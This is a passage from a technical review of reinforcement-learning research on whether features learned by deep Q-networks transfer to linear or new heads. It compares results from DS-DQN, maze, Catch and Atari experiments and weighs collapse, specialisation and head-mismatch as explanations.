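|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 15 | 47 | 401 |
| Space Invaders | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |
| Asterix | 8,929 | 4,401 | 6,012 |

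The DQN scores may be inflated, because they come from a single run per game, evaluated with the best weights found during training. Even so, DQN was far better at Breakout and Space Invaders. Liang and colleagues suggest that these games require a view of the whole screen, which features built from pairs of objects do not provide.

In Asterix, the linear learner with B-PROST features outscored DQN. Nearly every linear learner trained on DQN features failed in the miniature version of the same game. The two versions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a linear learner can learn to play Asterix if it has suitable features.

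A linear agent might have scored well by memorising sequences of actions, because the original Atari games always respond to the same actions in the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) checked this by making the emulator repeat the previous action with a probability of 25%. On Asterix, an algorithm that relied on memorised sequences fell from 6,909 points to 308. The linear agent with Blob-PROST features fell only from 4,173 to 3,411, still slightly above DQN's 3,123. On Space Invaders, the linear agent scored 583 and DQN scored 687. These agents trained for 50 million frames, a quarter as many as Liang and colleagues used.

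The hand-designed features also take little compute. On the same type of processor, Blob-PROST made between 56 and 300 decisions per second, depending on the game, while DQN made about five. Blob-PROST also needs no source network. But its features rely on the simple graphics of old video games, where an object is often a patch of a single colour, and they would be of little use for images from a robot's camera. DS-DQN provides a way to obtain features for a linear learner without designing them, although so far only on tasks much simpler than full Atari.

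### Related work in 2026

There appears to be no independent replication of the DS-DQN results. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) studies a related problem, in which linear Q-learners must reach a new goal in a familiar environment. Some use a successor representation, which describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits given less weight. Neighbouring states lead to many of the same places, so their features overlap. Others use one-hot features, which do not overlap between states.

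The learners with successor features adapted to the new goal in fewer episodes than those with one-hot features. They had an extra advantage because their features kept training along with the values instead of staying frozen. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat low state correlation as a goal in itself. The DS-DQN penalty distinguishes helpful overlap from harmful overlap only to the extent that states with similar raw inputs also have similar values.

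## Transfer with other heads and with fine-tuning

The DS-DQN experiments compared two sets of features using only one kind of learner, a linear head that updated from one transition at a time. Other researchers have reused value networks with small nonlinear heads, with better-equipped linear learners, or by fine-tuning every layer. These attempts often failed too, but collapse is only one of three likely reasons.

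If the features have collapsed, a linear learner trained on them should do poorly even on the source task. If they have specialised, keeping only the distinctions needed to predict the source task's values, they should work on that task but less well on target tasks that are less similar to it. A new head and the old hidden layers may also disrupt each other when trained together, which should harm fine-tuning but not a new head trained on frozen features. These explanations overlap, since specialisation may also lower the measured rank of the features, but their predictions differ enough to test.

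### A maze with 173 goals

Wang and colleagues first trained DQNs to reach one goal in their maze. They saved each network once it had finished 100 episodes in a row within the 100-step limit. Then they froze the features, attached a new head and trained only the head for 100,000 steps on each target task. Every open cell served as the goal in one task, including the original goal cell, which gave 173 target tasks. With 150 sets of features, there were 25,950 combinations.

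Features counted as transferring only if the new head learned faster than a network trained from scratch. This is a harder test than the one for DS-DQN, which compared two sets of frozen features. But the head also had more help, because it trained like a full DQN, with a replay buffer, a target network and the Adam optimiser, and the researchers tuned its learning rate for each design and target task.

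Most of the experiments used a nonlinear head with two hidden layers of 64 units. Wang and colleagues also tried a linear head and report that no frozen features then beat a fresh network. Miahi (2022), in *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis based on the same study, gives scores relative to a fresh network of the same kind. Multiplying them by the fresh networks' own scores gives the following comparison:

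| Features | Linear head | Nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fresh network | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| ReLU, frozen | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| ReLU, frozen, best auxiliary task | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| FTA, fresh network | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| FTA, frozen | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| FTA, frozen, best auxiliary task | 7.0 | 9.3 |

FTA is the fuzzy tiling activation, which turns each number into 20 outputs. Each score is the sum of ten measurements of the average return, so it cannot exceed 10.

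With a linear head, the frozen FTA features trained with the best auxiliary task beat a fresh FTA network by 19%, so the claim that no features helped a linear head is slightly too strong. But the fresh ReLU network did better than any frozen features with a linear head.

The fresh ReLU network scored higher with a linear head than with a nonlinear one, so a linear head is good enough for these goals if the features can adapt to the goal. Frozen ReLU features with a linear head scored less than half as much, so the problem must come from combining a linear head with features learned for another goal.

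Specialisation would explain this well. With a linear head, the source task needs at most four independent feature directions, one for the values of each action. The ReLU network has 32 units, and its loss does not reward it for using the other 28 directions to prepare for other goals. With FTA, a linear head can assign a separate weight to each of the 20 outputs, so it can represent nonlinear functions of x such as |x|. But the experiment did not measure how closely the best possible linear head could fit the values for each new goal, so some of the failures could be due to slow learning instead of missing information.

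### How performance changes with distance

Wang and colleagues ranked the goals by how similar their tasks were to the source task. For each goal, they calculated how often the best policy visits each cell from each starting point, giving less weight to later visits. The similarity of two tasks is the dot product of their weighted visit counts. This measure accounts for walls, so a goal just behind a wall can count as far away.

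With a nonlinear head, many ReLU features beat a network trained from scratch when the new goal was similar to the old one. For less similar goals, some ReLU features did almost as badly as a head trained directly on the pixels. FTA features worked about equally well for similar and dissimilar goals, and almost all of them beat an FTA network trained from scratch.

Specialisation predicts a drop for distant goals only, which a general difficulty with separating states would not obviously produce. The small number of units isn't the whole explanation, because ReLU networks with 640 units showed the same drop. Features from an untrained network were not competitive, so training on the source task did improve the features, but more for some goals than for others.

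The auxiliary tasks give further evidence of specialisation. VirtualVF5, the task that helped ReLU features most, required the network to learn action values for five additional goals, in the four corners and the centre of the maze. The features then had to support 20 more value functions, one for each combination of goal and action, and they transferred well even to distant goals. Predicting the next reward or reconstructing the image helped little.

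VirtualVF5's extra goals resemble the target tasks, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. ATC, which trains the network to give similar features to states a few steps apart, worked about as well without any extra goals. ATC also shifts the images at random, and the shifts alone gave similar results. Some of the benefit therefore does not come from predicting other value functions.

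### Medium orthogonality

Wang and colleagues then compared transfer scores with six properties of the features. One of them, complexity reduction, describes how gently the value changes as the features change. For each pair of states, they divide the difference in value by the distance between the features:

|V(s) − V(u)| / ‖φ(s) − φ(u)‖

Complexity reduction is based on the ratio of the difference between two states' values to the distance between their representations. The average of this ratio is divided by the largest average found in any network, and the result is subtracted from 1. Complexity reduction is high if states with very different values have representations that are far apart. Dynamics awareness compares the average distance between the representations of consecutive states with the average distance between those of random states, and is high when consecutive states are relatively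 close.

The features that transferred best had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness and medium orthogonality. Transfer was poor when orthogonality was almost zero, as we would expect if collapse is harmful. But features with very high orthogonality never transferred best, perhaps because a head needs some overlap to generalise from one cell to the next.

These correlations do not show why FTA transferred better. Every FTA network had higher diversity and higher complexity reduction than every ReLU network, so either property, or something else, could have been the cause. Complexity reduction also depends on the length of the feature vectors. Doubling every feature halves the ratio, but the vectors are no farther apart relative to their length.

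The auxiliary task VirtualVF5 improved transfer in ReLU networks but worsened it in FTA networks. It raised orthogonality in both, from almost zero to a medium level in the ReLU networks, and from a higher starting point to near the top of the range in the FTA networks. Transfer was worse near the top of the range, which Wang and colleagues offer as a likely explanation for the opposite effects. However, dynamics awareness changed as well, rising in the ReLU networks and falling in the FTA networks, so either property could account for the results.

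### Raising orthogonality on purpose

Miahi went a step further and added losses that target these properties directly. One loss tries to increase both dynamics awareness and orthogonality. It is the average of

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + β [ (φ(u)·φ(v))² − ‖φ(u)‖² − ‖φ(v)‖² ]

where s′ follows s, and u and v are randomly chosen states. The first term draws consecutive states together. The bracket pushes random states towards right angles, and its last two terms keep the features from shrinking to zero.

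With this loss, features transferred better in all three kinds of network: ReLU with 32 units, ReLU with 640 units, and FTA. The small ReLU networks improved the most and then did about equally well on near and distant goals. The large ReLU networks still did no better than a fresh network.

Another loss raised complexity reduction and orthogonality without drawing consecutive states together. It helped the small ReLU networks but badly damaged the other two kinds of network. In the large ReLU networks, orthogonality rose to almost 1, and the features transferred worse than those of an untrained network.

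Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether separating states helps, and the result depends on which states are separated. Separation helped when the features started out nearly parallel and neighbouring states stayed similar. The DS-DQN penalty works in much the same way, because it mostly does not separate states with similar inputs. Miahi's results therefore make the DS-DQN results more plausible, but they come from a nonlinear head, and both losses change more than one property at a time.

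### Frozen features across Atari game modes

Many Atari cartridges include variants of the same game, called modes. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and other modes have faster traffic or add trucks. Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow agents on only the default modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained the rest of the network from scratch on other modes for 10 million frames.

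The frozen features generally led to faster learning than a fresh network, even in Freeway modes with much heavier traffic. With untrained convolutional layers, the agent usually failed to learn. Complexity reduction also rose sharply during source training. In Freeway, the average ratio of value difference to feature distance fell from 4.178 with random features to 0.029 with trained ones, though longer feature vectors might explain part of the drop.

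The frozen part ends well before the last hidden layer. The new head has two branches, each with about 1.6 million weights in its first layer alone, so it has ample capacity to learn new features. The experiment shows that the early layers of a value network are reusable, but a linear learner normally receives the output of the last hidden layer, where the network may have discarded much more information.

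### When fine-tuning makes learning worse

If frozen features are too specialised, fine-tuning should let them adapt. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, found that it often did not help. They trained agents on ten Atari games, replaced the last layer with random weights, and continued training all the layers on each of the other games. One set of agents used double DQN, and the other used DQV, which learns the value of each state in a separate network alongside the action values. The researchers measured transfer by the area ratio

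r = (area under the transferred agent's learning curve − area for a fresh agent) / area for a fresh agent

A ratio of 0.5 usually means that the transferred agent collected 50% more reward over the whole of training. If we count any ratio between −0.1 and 0.1 as no real change, the 90 pairs of games for each method divide as follows:

| Method | Gain | Little change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQV | 23 | 18 | 49 |
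| Double DQN | 7 | 53 | 30 |

The ratios are hard to interpret in games where scores can be negative. Several ratios for Pong are below −1, which is possible only if the two areas have opposite signs. If the fresh agent's area is negative, a better transferred agent gets a lower ratio. Fishing Derby's ratios with DQV are the only ones that are positive for every source game, but scores in that game can be negative too, so these ratios may not represent real gains.

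Different Atari games may have too little in common, so Sabatelli and Geurts turned to Catch, in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball on a 21 × 21 grid. They made four versions, including one with a smaller paddle, one with visual noise around the paddle and the ball, and one with the picture upside down. Fine-tuning a DQN from one version to another never improved the area under the curve, and the ratios ranged from −0.016 to −0.486.

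They then trained each network again on the version it had already learned, with a new last layer. In one condition, they trained only this layer, and in the other, all the layers. The ratios below are averages over five runs:

| Version of Catch | New linear head, frozen features | New linear head, all layers train |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Smaller paddle | 0.141 | −0.218 |
| Visual noise | 0.674 | 0.393 |
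| Upside down | 0.059 | −0.236 |

With frozen features, the agent reached the best policy almost immediately. The area ratios are small in the easy versions because a fresh network also learns those quickly. Fine-tuned networks also improved quickly at first but ended up worse than fresh ones. On the version with visual noise, they caught only about 80% of the balls by the end of training, compared with nearly 100% for a fresh network, even though the area ratio was positive.

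Since the frozen features worked so well, the damage must have come from changing them. Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that a DQN has to coordinate its hidden layers with its head, and that a random head upsets this balance. We can see how from a single update. If the features of state s could move freely, gradient descent would change them by

φ(s) ← φ(s) + α δ w(a)

When w(a) is random, the features move in a random direction. If the new head underestimates an action in every state, the features of all states move in the same direction, which does not help distinguish them. By the time the head has learned reasonable weights, the features it needed may have changed.

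Sabatelli and Geurts also combined the hidden layers of a fine-tuned network with the head that had learned on frozen features. When they continued training, this hybrid improved, got worse and then learned steadily. They interpret the dip as the period in which the two parts adjust to each other. But the parts had never trained together, so some disruption was to be expected. An initial mismatch also doesn't explain why the fine-tuned networks in the main experiment failed to recover. A useful control would be to train the new head on frozen features before training all the layers. If mismatch is the cause, this should prevent most of the damage.

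The results with frozen features limit what we can conclude from DS-DQN. A linear head on ordinary DQN features can relearn a task very quickly, at least in the simple game Catch, where the head had only 768 weights and trained with a replay buffer. In MinAtar Asterix, linear learners without a replay buffer or target network almost always failed on DQN features, even though the game had not changed. Sabatelli and Geurts did not measure how similar the features of different states were, so their networks may not have collapsed, or the features may have been similar but the learner was able to learn from them anyway.

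Transfer can also help for reasons unrelated to the quality of the features. In a fifth version of Catch, the agent earned a reward only after catching five balls in a row. A DQN trained from scratch never learned this task, but one first trained on the original version did. An agent that already tends to move towards the ball is far more likely to find the reward.

### Fine-tuning with the old head

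If a random head causes the damage, keeping the old one should avoid it. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested this kind of fine-tuning, although its main question was whether regularisation makes features more reusable. DQNs were trained on the default modes of four Atari games for 50 million frames, then the whole network, including its old head, was trained for another 50 million frames on each of nine other variants.

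Some of the source networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The researchers also took these regularised networks and replaced the last layer before fine-tuning. Average scores over five runs on six of the nine variants were:

| Target | Fresh network | Ordinary source, old head | Regularised source, old head | Regularised source, new head |
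|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 4.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.9 |
| Freeway, changing speeds | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| HERO, starting at level 5 | 1,425 | 497 | 4,105 | 3,085 |
| HERO, starting at level 10 | 326 | 93 | 211 | 308 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 67.6 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 754 | 926 | 1,034 | 990 |

Even without regularisation, fine-tuning with the old head beat a fresh network on seven of the nine variants. With regularisation, it beat a fresh network on eight and scored higher than without regularisation on all nine. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) confirms, using a variant of Rainbow, that fine-tuning a value network trained on a basic version of an Atari game can help on other versions.

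Replacing the head lowered the final score on seven of the nine variants, as the mismatch explanation predicts. But most of the losses were modest, and networks with a new head still beat fresh ones on eight variants, so a random head does not always ruin good features. On the Space Invaders variant in the table, networks with a new head scored 681 after 10 million frames, compared with 204 for fresh ones.

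The old head also affects exploration. In the default mode of Freeway, an agent that only moves up scores 23. An agent whose old head favours moving up will find rewards in a harder mode long before one with a random head. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the gain in the harder mode, so the large drop when they replaced the head may have little to do with mismatched features.

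The effect of regularisation is harder to explain. Dropout and L2 could have kept the features more distinct, but the experiments did not measure correlation or rank. Regularised networks scored lower than ordinary ones on all four source tasks, including 34 against 73 on Breakout and 6,506 against 9,034 on HERO, yet they were better starting points for new tasks. The network that plays best therefore does not necessarily have the most reusable features.

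There is also some direct evidence of specialisation. While training an ordinary DQN on the default mode of Freeway, Farebrother and colleagues regularly tested it on other modes without fine-tuning it on them. On the two modes with heavier traffic, its score rose at first and then fell, even though it kept improving on the default mode. With regularisation, the scores on the other modes kept rising for most of training. These scores reflect the whole policy and not only the features, but collapse alone would not explain why performance diverged between modes.

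### Linear heads on unchanged Atari games

The results on Catch might not carry over to harder games. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, tried a similar test with Rainbow on the Atari games Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first two or four of the network's five layers, either froze or fine-tuned them, and gave the remaining layers new random weights. With four layers frozen, only the last layer could learn. That layer is linear in the features, but Rainbow's values are not exactly linear in them because it predicts a distribution of returns.

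Reusing features on the game that produced them gave mixed results. On Krull, a new last layer on top of these features learned faster than a fresh network and reached a higher score. On Berzerk, it had no advantage. On River Raid, it failed to learn a useful policy, though the original last layer had played well with the same features.

The failure on River Raid is the result most like the failures on Asterix, and features that are too similar for the learner to separate quickly could explain it. Another possible explanation is that the learner has to collect its own data. A new head plays badly at first and may reach situations that had become rare by the end of source training, and the old features may represent those poorly. With only three runs per condition and no measurements of similarity, we cannot tell which explanation is right. We can rule out specialisation, because the game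 stayed the same, and a mismatch during joint training, because the features were frozen.

Fine-tuning generally did better than freezing, unlike in Catch. On River Raid, all six kinds of agent did worse than a fresh network when their layers were frozen, but only two did worse after fine-tuning. Sabatelli and Geurts argue that three games are too few to be conclusive. Even so, these results are evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning with a new head is harmful.

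In *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Levine and colleagues refitted the last layer by least squares every 500,000 steps, then continued training the whole network from the new layer. The fit used the million transitions in the replay buffer and penalized large changes from the old weights. The highest average score was 13,637 on Asterix, compared with 6,012 for DQN, and 3,361 on Space Invaders, compared with 1,976. Refitting also gave higher scores on Breakout, Q\*bert and Bowling. These DQN scores come from earlier published work, but the refitted agents also scored higher than the researchers' own DQN on the three games for which the paper shows learning curves.

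Replacing the head during training can therefore help if the replacement fits the features. The best refitted weights were close to the old ones, so refitting was far less disruptive than using a random head. The result is consistent with the mismatch explanation and shows that a DQN's own head may not make the best use of its features, even though the two trained together.

Least squares did poorly when Levine and colleagues used only new data from the current policy, and much better when they used the more varied data in the replay buffer. A linear learner without a buffer may face the same problem, because its recent experience covers only a small part of the game.

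A more recent test compares features from networks trained with different losses. *Stop Regressing* (2024) replaces the squared error with a classification loss. The method divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network predicts a probability for each. In a version called HL-Gauss, a target of 3.7 becomes a smooth bump of probability centred on 3.7, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this bump and the prediction.

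After 200 million frames of training on Atari, the researchers froze each network's last hidden layer and trained a new linear head from scratch to play using its features. Networks trained with cross-entropy gave better results than those trained with squared error, and HL-Gauss gave the best. How well a linear head can use a value network's features therefore depends partly on the loss, even when all the networks learn by bootstrapping.

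*Stop Regressing* attributes the difference to more expressive features. Predicting many probabilities may require more varied features than predicting a single number, much as learning about five extra goals did in the maze. However, the networks trained with HL-Gauss also played better, so a new head might have done better because its features came from an agent that had seen more of each game. Comparing networks with equal scores, as the DS-DQN experiments did, would help to rule this out.

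### Which explanation fits which experiment

The experiments differ in which layers train, how they learn and how far the task changes:

| Experiment | Layers that train | Learning method | Change in task | Result compared with a fresh network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, maze | Linear head | DQN, Adam | Goal moves | Mostly worse |
| Wang and colleagues, maze | Small nonlinear head | DQN, Adam | Goal moves | Better with FTA; with ReLU, often only for similar goals |
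| Wang and colleagues, Atari | Large nonlinear head | Rainbow | New mode | Generally better |
| Sabatelli and Geurts, Catch | Linear head | DQN | None | Better |
| Sabatelli and Geurts, Catch | All, new head | DQN | None | Mixed, with worse final play |
| Sabatelli and Geurts, Atari | All, new head | DQV or double DQN | New game | Mostly no gain or worse |
| Farebrother and colleagues, Atari | All, old head | DQN | New mode | Mostly better |
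| Tyo and Lipton, Atari | Last layer | Rainbow | None | Better, equal or much worse |

The clearest contrast is between the linear heads in the maze and in Catch, which were both trained on frozen features with a replay buffer and a target network. The head learned almost at once in Catch, where the task stayed the same, but ReLU features did worse than starting from scratch in the maze, where the goal moved. The games and networks also differ, but specialisation to the original task accounts for both results without assuming that the features were too similar for linear learners in general.

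Mismatch explains why fine-tuning did worse than frozen features in Catch, and perhaps some of the losses in transfer between Atari games. It cannot explain the DS-DQN results, because the hidden layers in that experiment did not change after the new head was added.

Collapse has the least direct support here, partly because few of these researchers looked for it. Only the maze study both measured how similar the features of different states were and tested their reuse. Nearly parallel features transferred badly, which agrees with the DS-DQN results, but nearly orthogonal ones did not transfer best. The most distinctive prediction of collapse concerns linear heads on an unchanged task, and the evidence there is mixed. The head failed on River Raid but succeeded on Krull and all four versions of Catch. None of those experiments recorded the correlation between states, which might explain the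 difference.
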